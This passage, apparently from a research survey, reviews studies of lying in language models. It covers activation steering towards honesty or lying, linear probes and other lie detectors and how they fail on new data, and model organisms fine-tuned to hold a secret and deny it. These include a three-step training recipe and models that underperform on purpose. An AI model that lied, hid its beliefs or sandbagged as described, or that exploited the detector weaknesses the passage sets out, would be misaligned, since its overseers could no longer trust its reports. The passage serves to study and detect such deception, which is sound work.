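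Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. When they generated new traces for the same dilemma, models switched from deception to honesty much more often than the reverse. This could simply reflect how often the models choose honesty. If a model recommends honesty 80% of the time on a given dilemma, a new sample will reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones. Their internal tests, which are more informative, took the final activations from pairs of traces that reached the same answer and moved gradually from one to the other. In Gemma-3-12B, the answer's probability stayed above one half along all 192 paths between honest traces, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. In Qwen-3-4B, the difference was small and appeared only after they added noise.

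*The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes attempts to change whether a Gemma model lied in a hidden-role game. The attempts adjusted features that a sparse autoencoder had identified and whose labels mentioned deception. Suppressing three of them as far as possible occasionally prevented a lie but made the text much less coherent. Only one feature, labelled "People falling for deception or trickery", could make the model lie when it otherwise would not.

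Liu and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to two models in 16 short scenarios about whether a customer was eligible for something. Just before the models answered, the lens showed weaker support for "yes" under a deceptive prompt than under an honest one. The deceptive prompt explicitly told the models to deny eligibility, so this part of the study concerns instructed lies. The weaker support may also simply reflect the "no" that the models were about to give.

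Casey and colleagues report the largest reduction in deception. They added an honesty direction from earlier work to Qwen3.6-27B while it played the informed agent in the room game. Without steering, the model acted deceptively in 86% of 49 runs. At four increasing steering strengths, the rate was 67%, 35%, 4% and 0%. The model secured a food room for itself in 80% of runs without steering but only 27% at the highest strength. However, the researchers had switched off the model's reasoning mode and limited its private notes to 300 characters. When they replayed recorded games without that limit, the notes became more repetitive as the steering grew stronger.

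## Steering models towards honesty or lying

In steering, the experimenter adds a fixed vector to the model's activations at one or more layers while the model writes its reply, whereas patching and ablation replace or delete activations. The weights stay the same, and the experimenter can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect by changing the number that multiplies the vector.

### Calculating and adding the vector

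Most methods start from pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the behaviour of interest. In one pair from Huan and colleagues, the first prompt asks for a factual description of the capital of France, and the second asks for a description that intentionally gives Berlin as the capital. The remaining steps are:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store an activation from the same layer and position.
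2. Subtract the lying activation from the honest one.
3. Combine the differences from all pairs into one vector v, by averaging them or by taking their first principal component.
4. Choose a layer and a strength λ, usually by trying several.
5. During generation, change the residual stream h at that layer to h + λv.

Suppose the honest states at some layer average (3, 1) and the lying states average (1, 3). Then v = (2, −2). The output vectors are again (1, 0) for "Canberra" and (0, 1) for "Sydney", and later layers add nothing. In a new lying run the state is (1, 2.5), so "Sydney" has a probability of 82%. Adding 0.5v changes the state to (2, 1.5), so "Canberra" now has a probability of 62%.

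The steering strength λ matters even in this toy model. With λ = 0.25 the state is (1.5, 2) and the model still answers "Sydney", so counting only answers would show no effect. With λ = 3 the state is (7, −3.5), far from both averages. The toy model still answers "Canberra", but the later layers of a real network were not trained on states like that and may produce nonsense.

Steering methods also differ in where they measure activations and where they add the resulting vector. For reasoning models, *The Point of No Return* averages activations over the whole sentence in which the model turns to deception, and adds the result only at selected attention heads.

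### Three methods from 2023

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and did not study lies told on request. A probe on a single attention head in LLaMA-7B could tell true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. Probe accuracy was about 40 points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. The researchers took this gap as a sign that the model had information about what was true that its answers did not reflect.

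They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output x of each one:

x′ = x + α σ θ

Here θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the steering strength. Their preferred α was 15, which moved each head's output by 15 standard deviations, well outside its usual range.

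A model can score perfectly on truth by answering "I have no comment" every time, so the main measure multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Steering raised this combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For Vicuna, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which means that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%.

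The choice of direction made a large difference. In LLaMA-7B, the combined score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's own direction and 42.3% with the difference of means. When each method could use 5% of the questions, the simpler method of putting worked examples in the prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering and 51.4% for the two together.

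These gains are only indirect evidence about lying, because a model that repeats a popular misconception may have learned it as fact or may be imitating text in which people repeat it. Li and colleagues also found small improvements on other question sets with the same vectors, including a rise from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU exam questions, so the effect was not limited to misconceptions.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) turned the idea into a general research programme centred on how models represent concepts such as honesty. Its methods achieved the best TruthfulQA results at the time.

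The third method, contrastive activation addition, comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). It uses pairs of multiple-choice questions that are identical except for the final letter, "A" or "B", where one letter stands for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The method averages the differences in activations at that letter over many pairs and adds the result to the activations at every position after the user's prompt.

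In Llama-2-13B-chat, adding a hallucination vector raised the probability of the made-up answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. The sycophancy vector worked less well. Subtracting it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. On free-form replies from the 7B model, the sycophancy vector worked in both directions, though sycophancy was rare there. GPT-4 rated the replies' sycophancy at 0.58 out of 10 without steering, 1.26 with the vector added and 0.26 with it subtracted.

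Steering a model towards honesty may reduce its general ability, although Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering hardly affects it. They tested the 13B model on 570 MMLU questions, each cut down to two options. Without steering, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. Someone who wanted a more honest model would subtract the hallucination or sycophancy vector. Subtracting the hallucination vector reduced the probability to 0.57, and subtracting the sycophancy vector reduced it to 0.58. Guessing would score 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector removed almost half of the model's lead over chance.

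### Averages that hide reversals

A steering vector can raise the average logit difference even when it has the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. For example, if it raises the difference by 3 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 1 on another 40, the average still rises by 1.4.

Steering often shifts individual inputs in the opposite direction from the one intended. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) calls such inputs "anti-steerable" and found that they made up almost half of many datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of writing the training prompts. All of them shifted the average in the intended direction but moved 29% to 43% of the samples the wrong way.

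The 2025 study also found that steering vectors tend to be less reliable when the differences from individual pairs point in less similar directions, which researchers can check before steering. For example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and so do (2, 6) and (2, −6), so both sets give the same steering vector. But the first two differences point in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, while the second two are nearly opposite, with a similarity of −0.8.

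*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises the 2024 tests on Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-14B-chat. Part of the unreliability came from a preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even when the training data were balanced. Behaviours that were easy or hard to steer in one model tended to be so in the other. Vectors had weaker effects when the prompt contained instructions that were absent from training, and they worked best where the model already showed the desired behaviour. Correcting an instructed lie is the opposite case, because the prompt tells the model to lie and the vector is meant to make it honest.

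### Steering Llama-3.1 under a lying prompt

Huan and colleagues built 200 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and took the first principal component of the differences at each layer. Because a principal component can be unrelated to what the differences have in common, they steered only in layers where all 200 differences pointed the same way along it. Layers 10 to 15 passed this test, and these are also the layers where blocking attention had disrupted lying.

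When prompted to lie, the model answered honestly 20% of the time. Adding the honesty vector with λ = 1 raised this rate to 60%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0%. This is a large effect for a vector that is the same for every question, but it is weaker than the effect of zeroing twelve heads. The team measured the head-zeroing effect, however, on questions selected because the model nearly always lied about them.

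The fall to 0% says little about whether the vector can create lies, because the model was already under instruction to lie and had only 20 points left to lose. A better test would subtract the vector while the model answers an ordinary question. The MMLU results come closest to this:

| λ (positive is towards honesty) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.1% |
| 0 | 61.3% |
| 0.5 | 59.4% |
| 1.0 | 59.7% |

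Steering towards honesty lowered exam scores by about two points. Steering towards lying lowered them by four at half the strength, but this drop may be the intended effect rather than damage to the model, because a working lying vector should make a model answer exam questions wrongly. Reading the wrong answers, or asking the model to explain them, could help to tell which it is.

Huan and colleagues also plotted the model's states in two dimensions. In the steered layers, steering moved states from lying runs part of the way towards those from truthful runs. This was nearly guaranteed, because the steering vector is itself a difference between honest and lying states. The later layers are more informative, because the states kept moving towards the truthful ones even though no vector was added there. This suggests that once the vector has shifted the state far enough, the model's usual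 processing moves it closer still to the truthful states.

The vector did not point straight at the truthful states. Huan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts differed from those in the plot, and that a principal component follows the direction of greatest variation, which does not necessarily lead to the centre of the truthful states. A larger λ therefore also adds more of whatever else the vector contains, which may be why strong steering makes text less coherent.

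### White lies, malicious lies and sales talk

The same team derived vectors for particular kinds of lie. One separates white lies, meant kindly, from malicious ones. The other separates lies of commission, which state a falsehood, from lies of omission, which leave out something important. An omission without a false statement is not a lie in the sense used in most of this research, but it can mislead just as well. The table gives the share of replies that showed each kind when the prompt asked for it, with 100 test cases per kind:

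| Kind of lie requested | No steering | Steered towards it | Steered away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34% | 44% | 9% |
| Malicious | 56% | 71% | 5% |
| Commission | 75% | 95% | 6% |
| Omission | 96% | 98% | 13% |

Suppressing a kind of lie worked much better than amplifying it, partly because some rates of lying were already high. But a model that stops telling malicious lies has not necessarily become honest. In one example, the prompt tells the model to be a malicious liar about a user's slightly burnt, bad-tasting cake. Adding the malicious vector makes the model claim that lead paint has seeped into the batter. When the vector is subtracted instead, the model compares the cake to the work of a Parisian pastry chef, which is also false.

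Huan and colleagues conclude that the kinds of lie are separable inside the model. But the cake example suggests that the malicious vector may simply encode hostility as opposed to kindness, whether or not the statement is true. Adding the honesty vector along with the malicious one removed the mention of lead paint but kept the insult, so the two vectors control partly different things. Applying the malicious vector while a model gives honest criticism would show whether it affects anything besides tone.

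They also tested steering where the model had only an incentive to lie. A salesperson model answered three rounds of questions from a buyer who had heard a rumour about one of the product's faults. One judge model compared the replies with the product's specification and scored their honesty out of 10. A second judge, without the specification, scored how good the product sounded. The test used 20 salesperson personalities, from one that would do anything to make a sale to one that valued long-term customers.

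More honest sales agents generally got lower sales scores. Steering agents towards honesty usually lowered their sales scores too, but by less than switching to a more honest personality did. The steered agents therefore formed a better Pareto frontier, which is the set of results where neither honesty nor sales can improve without the other getting worse.

A frontier consists of the best results, so adding runs tends to push it outwards even when the extra runs differ only by chance. But steering in the dishonest direction also added runs and did not improve the frontier at most honesty levels, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation.

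In one conversation, the model played a salesperson offering a bicycle helmet whose material causes severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users. The unsteered model first told a buyer with sensitive skin that "only a tiny fraction" had problems, while the steered model disclosed the danger in its first answer. The honesty score rose from 4 to 7 and, in this case, the sales score also rose, from 3 to 4. But the steered model also invented details, naming plastics and alternative helmets that the specification does not mention.

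### Zero out of eight

A much smaller experiment from June 2026 suggests the opposite. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) concludes that deception in the models it tested can be detected but not steered. It reports that probes detected lies across three model families with an average AUROC of 0.93, but that steering along a deception direction neither produced lies nor reversed them.

Nyoma tested steering on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using eight facts that it answered correctly. Nyoma averaged the difference between lying and honest activations at several layers and added this vector at various strengths. Steering removed the correct word from all eight answers, but the new answers were not plausible lies. The model answered "Harmony" when asked about Mercury and "Snowfall" when asked about Everest. When Nyoma counted only specific, plausible false answers, the score fell from eight to zero at every layer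 and strength. Moderate steering only made the model say that it was unsure. Subtracting the vector from lying runs did not restore the correct answer in any of the eight cases.

The first criterion had the same flaw as P(lying), which counts every reply except the right answer as a lie. If no one had read the replies, the experiment would have been published as a complete success.

Eight items can rule out only a large effect. If steering worked 30% of the time, it would still fail on all eight about 6% of the time. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, steering raised honesty from 20% to 60%, so it corrected about half of the dishonest answers. At that rate, it would fail on all eight items only 0.4% of the time. The difference between the two studies is therefore probably not due to chance alone. It could come from the size of the model, the prompts or the number of layers, since Huan and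 colleagues steered six layers together.

The figure of 0.93 also comes from the probes, not from the vector Nyoma added. To compare models with different internal coordinates, Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations of 48 neutral prompts and trained the probes on those lists of similarities. The steering vector was an ordinary difference of means within one model. Nyoma calls the probe direction and the steering vector the same direction, but the experiment does not establish this.

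The prompts may explain the failure. Most of the lies came from a template that invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The average difference between them therefore reflects fiction as well as falsehood, and the steered answers did read like fiction. But a direction taken from a bluffing game worked no better, so the template may not be the whole explanation.

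*Rift* also reports a small positive result with GPT-2 small, which Nyoma fine-tuned to give wrong answers after a trigger word. Adding an honest-minus-deceptive vector raised the average number of correct answers on 20 new facts from 7.7 to 10.0 across three training runs. This means that "not writable" describes only one model and one set of vectors.

### A vector from models trained on wrong answers

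In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the activations of the two versions almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. Zolfaghari does not assume that the versions trained on wrong answers retained knowledge of the right ones.

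Zolfaghari then added the direction from the correct version to the wrong one while the correct version was answering questions. The strength is a multiple of the average length of the activations at that layer. The table gives the share of wrong answers for four of the models, with 60 answers in each cell:

| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
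| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 50% | 55% | 50% | 48% | 55% |

If the direction controlled wrong answers, the figures should rise steadily from left to right. In Llama, they rose to about 80% whether Zolfaghari added or subtracted the vector at a strength of 1, which looks like damage to the model. The sample replies support this, since many were a word or short string repeated dozens of times. The automatic scoring compared the meaning of each reply with reference answers, which is worthless for gibberish. For most of the other models, the changes were not much larger than the sampling error of about 6.5 points on each figure. Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about whether the direction causes wrong answers.

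The test conditions made it hard for steering to succeed. A strength of 1 means adding a vector of the same length as the activation. Zolfaghari also steered at the layer where the probe worked best, which was layer 1 in Llama, layer 2 in Qwen and layer 3 in Gemma-2-9B. Successful studies mostly steer in the middle of the network.

The steering direction may also have captured something other than honesty. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell them apart with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning evidently leaves a trace that a probe can detect whatever the training data contain. This trace pointed in a largely different direction from the one used for steering, so it probably does not account for everything the probes found. But when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC of the original direction fell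 to 0.52–0.59, which suggests that the direction depended heavily on the wording.

### Steering only when the state looks dishonest

Adding the same vector to every token's state also changes states that needed no correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tests two alternatives on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. Both measure where a token's state lies along the honesty direction and change it only if it is on the dishonest side of a boundary. One method moves the state to a fixed target among the honest states, and the other reflects it across the boundary.

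In the toy example, the boundary lies halfway between the two averages, where both numbers are equal. Reflection turns the lying state (1, 2.5) into (2.5, 1). The target method, aiming at the honest average, turns it into (2.75, 0.75). Neither method changes a state that is already honest, such as (2.5, 1.2), whereas uniform steering would push it further.

In each training pair, the model played a role in which it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user asked about it. The two prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Fifty such scenarios were enough to derive the vector. All three methods made the model much more honest on new scenarios, but uniform steering lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and made long conversations more repetitive. Reflection preserved ability best.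 The target method harmed Llama because Llama's states on neutral text often fell near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the method kept correcting text unrelated to honesty.

On MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, the target method raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and reflection raised it to 75.5%. This score counts evasive replies as honest, so some of the gain could come from replies that avoid the question. Herbster and colleagues contrast the result with earlier work in which steering reduced lying on MASK by only 15%. They attribute much of the difference to better training pairs and a search for the best layer, which was around layer 26 of 80.

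They also steered the impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors must deceive the rest of the crew. The crew's share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. The crew may have won more often because the impostors became more honest, or simply because they became worse at the game. The same doubt applies to the honesty vector that Casey and colleagues used in the room game, which also made the agent worse at securing food.

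A random vector is a useful control for this kind of damage. Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (*CBMAS*, 2026) used one in GPT-2 small, along with a vector at right angles to the steering vector. They studied reassuring replies, not lies, and varied the steering strength in small steps. At layer 6, the preference for the reassuring answer rose steadily with the strength of the real vector and stayed flat with both controls. By layer 11, the last layer, much of the effect had faded. They take the small change in the final predictions as a sign that the text stayed fluent, but it could equally mean that the steering hardly reached the output.

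### Why a readable direction may not control the answer

A probe can use any direction that separates honest from lying activations, but steering requires a direction along which changing the activations affects what the later layers do. The direction along which activations differ most between two sets of prompts may have almost no influence on the answer.

Suppose each state has a third number, which is 5 when the prompt invites a fiction game and 0 otherwise, and later layers don't use it to choose an answer. All the lying prompts use the game, so the honest-minus-lying vector might be (0.1, −0.1, −5). A probe can detect every lie from the third number alone. But for the lying state (1, 2.5, 5), adding the vector once narrows Sydney's lead of 1.5 by only 0.2. Reversing the lead takes a strength above 7.5, which pushes the third number below −32, far outside its normal range of 0 to 5.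 In a real network, other components may read that number for other purposes, so the text would probably become incoherent before the answer changed. This mechanism could produce the pattern in *Rift*, where detection was excellent but steering gave no control and made the text incoherent at high strength.

Detecting lying and steering it can also work best at different layers. In Llama-2-7B-chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that the effect of steering dropped steeply around layer 17, and they suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information. Huan and colleagues saw the strongest signal of lying in layers 15 to 30 but steered in layers 10 to 15. A late layer may clearly represent a decision that the model has already passed on to other parts of the network.

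Steering a model to lie may also be harder than steering it to stop lying. A vector can restore the truth just by weakening whatever is suppressing an answer the model has already retrieved, but to create a lie it has to make the model find a false answer that fits the question. One fixed vector cannot supply "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and "Lyon" as the capital of France, so it can work only if the model has a process for selecting false answers that the vector can trigger.

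### What successful steering says about the cause

Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to the vector, but not that the lie arose from a change along the same direction. Suppose an attention head turns the honest state (3, 1) into (1, 2.5) by adding (−2, 1.5). Adding (1, −1), which lies along a different direction, restores "Canberra" even though the head still adds (−2, 1.5). A vector derived from travel articles about Canberra might also restore the answer.

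Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered the model with an honesty vector they had derived before the fine-tuning, which raised the score to 79.4%. If steering had only undone the effect of the fine-tuning, the score should have returned to about 56%. The vector evidently pushes the model towards honesty whatever made it dishonest, which helps in correcting dishonesty but makes the vector less useful for finding its cause.

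As with ablating the heads, steering with the vector may simply weaken the model's response to any unusual instruction. The same control, asking the steered model for an Australian city other than the capital, would test this.

Researchers can test whether a lie works through a particular direction by measuring how far the instruction to lie moves the state along that direction, then reversing only that movement. In the example with the attention head, this changes (1, 2.5) to (2.75, 0.75) and fully restores Canberra's original lead of 2, so the lie does work through the direction. Ghosh ran a test of this kind by removing truth directions from models playing a historical scholar, which undid little of the persona's effect.

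## Whether the signals transfer to other models, tasks and trained lies

Most results so far come from a few models, a narrow range of prompts, and lies the model was told to tell. To find out whether a lie detector works more widely, researchers can fit a new probe to another model's activations, try an existing probe on kinds of lie that its training data did not include, or try it on lies a model was trained to tell. A method may pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

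None of these studies applies a probe fitted on Llama to Qwen, because the two networks use different internal coordinates. The patching studies found a few influential attention heads in several models, but the heads differed between models. The two largest studies of trained lies fit a separate probe even for a fine-tuned copy of a model.

### A detection rate that fell from 96% to 73%

Several later studies start from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Other papers call its detector the Apollo probe because the researchers worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using factual sentences that followed a system prompt asking for either honesty or deception. They then tested it in more realistic situations, including role-plays in which the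 model's character has an incentive to lie, and reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%.

The probe scores every token, and a reply's score is the average over its tokens. The researchers meant to set the cut-off so that 1% of replies to everyday requests from a dataset called Alpaca would exceed it. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could match the published figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the replies, instead of the 99th percentile of the replies' averages. With the cut-off corrected, the detection rate on the role-plays fell from 96% to 73.2%.

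The mistake could have made the cut-off too low, because pooling tokens gives long replies more weight than short ones. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and the other 20 have 5 tokens each, all scoring 0.8. Only 100 of the 196,100 tokens score 0.8, so the 99th percentile of the tokens is 0.1. But 2% of the replies average 0.8, so the 99th percentile of the replies is 0.8. A lie that scores 0.5 would be caught using the pooled cut-off but missed using the correct one.

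The correction doesn't change the AUROC, but it shows how easily a detection rate at a fixed cut-off can change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer to use, changed the rate a great deal.

The choice of Alpaca is another weakness. Apollo Research reports that the probe fires far less on Alpaca replies, which are unrelated to deception, and suggests that it may partly detect text about deception, not just deceptive text. A cut-off that flags 1% of Alpaca replies could therefore flag many more honest replies in conversations where the model might plausibly lie.

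### Lies outside the training data

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on a broader set of lies, both prompted and trained. The detectors included Apollo-style probes and an older method from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The older method asks the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions after a suspicious reply and trains a classifier on the log-probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". Both kinds of detector had a balanced accuracy close to chance in many settings.

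Linear probes can rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies on new data. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* on a lie-detection contest reports that all five linear probes tested did this on at least one unfamiliar dataset, as a generic deception probe did on MASK.

More flexible detectors can fail too. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, training them on half of the lie types in the study. On those types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other half it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model. Combining more datasets did not help. A detector trained on cases where a model denied being able to read ASCII art also worked on cases where a model played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie rarely caught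 deliberate underperformance.

Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting, such as agreeing with the user or denying an ability. This weakness also matters when developers use a detector during training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes using a lie detector to choose which replies trusted reviewers check. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but the method became unreliable when the new data differed from the detector's training data.

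Some of these failures may come from wrong labels. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled a reply as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer under a neutral prompt. When a stronger model reviewed the labels with full information, about 25% changed. One part of *Liars' Bench* uses exam questions about hazardous subjects, and counts a wrong answer as a possible lie if the model answers correctly when the question sounds harmless. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the Llama-3.3-70B samples, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. If every disputed lie were an honest answer, a perfect detector would seem to catch only 66% of the lies. Errors on that scale would considerably lower a good score, but could not reduce it to chance.

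### Evidence that the model knows better

A correct answer key is not enough to identify a lie, because a lie also requires the model to represent its own statement as false. Smith and colleagues argue that a test of lie detection needs evidence of this belief, and that a test for deception in the strict sense also needs evidence of how the model would behave in other situations. They compare reflexive deception to a stick insect, which causes false beliefs in birds without planning anything.

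The problem is worst for trained lies, because fine-tuning may have taught the model an automatic response or a sincere error, as with the model that gives wrong answers to any user called Alice. If a probe finds nothing unusual, it may have missed a lie, or there may have been no lie to detect.

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms with public weights and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of these groups wrote that its deliberately underperforming models probably did not think of themselves as underperforming. In another family, a model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. This is better evidence, but the model could have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

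The best case was a set of models trained to assume a user's gender and deny knowing it. A model that has really learned that its user is female should also use feminine forms in situations unlike those in training. In new tests by Cooney and colleagues, the original model trained to assume a female user still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

Many of these organisms use Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable at describing itself even without special training. When asked 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and similar topics, the ordinary model gave false confessions on four, including one to having a hidden objective. On another set of questions, it falsely confessed to behaviours 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. This makes it hard to label a denial from such a model as a lie or an honest answer.

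### Thirteen models with a secret

In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published model organisms designed to avoid these problems. They trained versions of two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each with one of seven kinds of secret. Two of the secrets concern the user's gender. The others include inventing citations on AI safety, promoting the model itself over its rivals, and answering maths questions wrongly in English but not in other languages. One combination of model and secret failed because the model did not lie consistently, which left 13 organisms.

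The training had three main steps:

1. Write a system prompt that describes the secret behaviour and tells the model to deny it.
2. Collect the model's reasoning and replies on about 2,000 questions under this prompt, with small corrections by another model.
3. Remove the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the corrected reasoning and replies.

The finished models state the secret in their reasoning and deny it in their replies. The researchers treated the reasoning as evidence of the belief and kept only replies whose reasoning clearly showed it. A model might have learned to write such reasoning without holding the belief, so they also tested situations unlike the training data. Among the gender models, Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles, the maths models reasoned about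 underperforming.

For comparison, the researchers built a set of prompted lies called Varied Deception. It has about 5,000 replies to trivia questions, under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They compared four detectors on the two sets: the Apollo probe, the unrelated questions, a new Did-You-Lie probe, and a language model that judges the whole transcript, including the reasoning but not the system prompt.

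The Did-You-Lie probe reads a model's activations at the "yes" or "no" it gives when asked "Did you lie in the last message?" Its training data include honest answers, lies followed by a confession and lies followed by a denial. "No" can therefore follow either an honest answer or a lie, so the probe has to use more than the word itself. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that researchers there also recommended follow-up questions, and judged simple transcripts of instructed lies too easy or too unrealistic to be informative.

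### Better on larger models, worse on trained lies

Refitting the detectors worked for prompted lies across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors were more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.64 on Qwen3-4B and 0.95 on the much more capable GLM-4.7.

The trend is loose, however. The Apollo probe scored 0.84 on both Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the comparison, and the far weaker Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the trend in the judge's scores reflects whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, which writes out its reasoning, and 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't.

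Trained lies were much harder to detect. These are the median results on the two Qwen models and the organisms built from them:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

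The judge did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

Some of this fall comes from the cut-offs. The Apollo probe still ranked a trained lie above an honest answer about three times out of four (an AUROC of about 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Most lies and most honest answers must therefore have scored on the same side of the cut-off, which the researchers had set on Alpaca replies. The Did-You-Lie probe had the same AUROC, so it ranked lies no better overall, and its higher balanced accuracy suggests that its cut-off transferred better.

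Both the task and the way the model acquired the lie had changed, so either could also have contributed to the fall. To separate them, Cooney and colleagues gave the system prompt about the user's gender to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned to lie. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were still near chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. These two detectors evidently fail on this kind of denial even when a prompt requests it, so their failure on the trained gender models is weak evidence about trained lies in particular. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline on the trained version is better evidence that fine-tuning itself makes a lie harder to detect.

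Training on more varied prompts did not fix the probes' poor transfer to new tasks. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe with the targeted prompts that Natarajan and colleagues had written for different kinds of deception. Its median balanced accuracy on Varied Deception fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others.

### The circularity of verifying a belief

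To prove that a model organism is lying, researchers must establish what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. A testbed can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose. Cooney and colleagues point out that this applies to their own work. They selected lies where the model's written reasoning reveals the secret, which favours a judge that reads the reasoning and excludes any model that deceives people without writing anything incriminating.

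The selection may also help the probes, because a belief explicit enough to appear in the reasoning could be easier to read from the activations than one the model never puts into words. If so, even the poor results in the table overstate how well the probes would detect lies that nobody yet knows how to expose. The model organisms were also trained to imitate a model that was following a system prompt, so their lies may resemble prompted lies more than lies that emerge by accident during ordinary training.

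Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. A moderately accurate detector can be one of several tools for investigating a model, even if it sometimes responds to general misbehaviour. A detector must be much more reliable to justify 95% confidence in a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal", and they conclude that current detectors cannot support such claims.

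### 163,016 transcripts and larger probes

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reported strong results on seven of the same organisms, using far more training data and probes that take input from more of the network. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood and half in an honest statement.

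Nearly all of these falsehoods contradict a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the same transcript, so the researchers could label them without studying the model that would later read them. They call a falsehood "introspective" when its label depends on the model, as when a model denies having a hidden goal. They wanted to know whether probes trained on falsehoods of the first kind would detect introspective ones.

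About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question about an earlier reply. With the Australian example, the four combinations would be:

| Earlier answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | Honest |
| Canberra | No | False |
| Sydney | Yes | False |
| Sydney | No | Honest |

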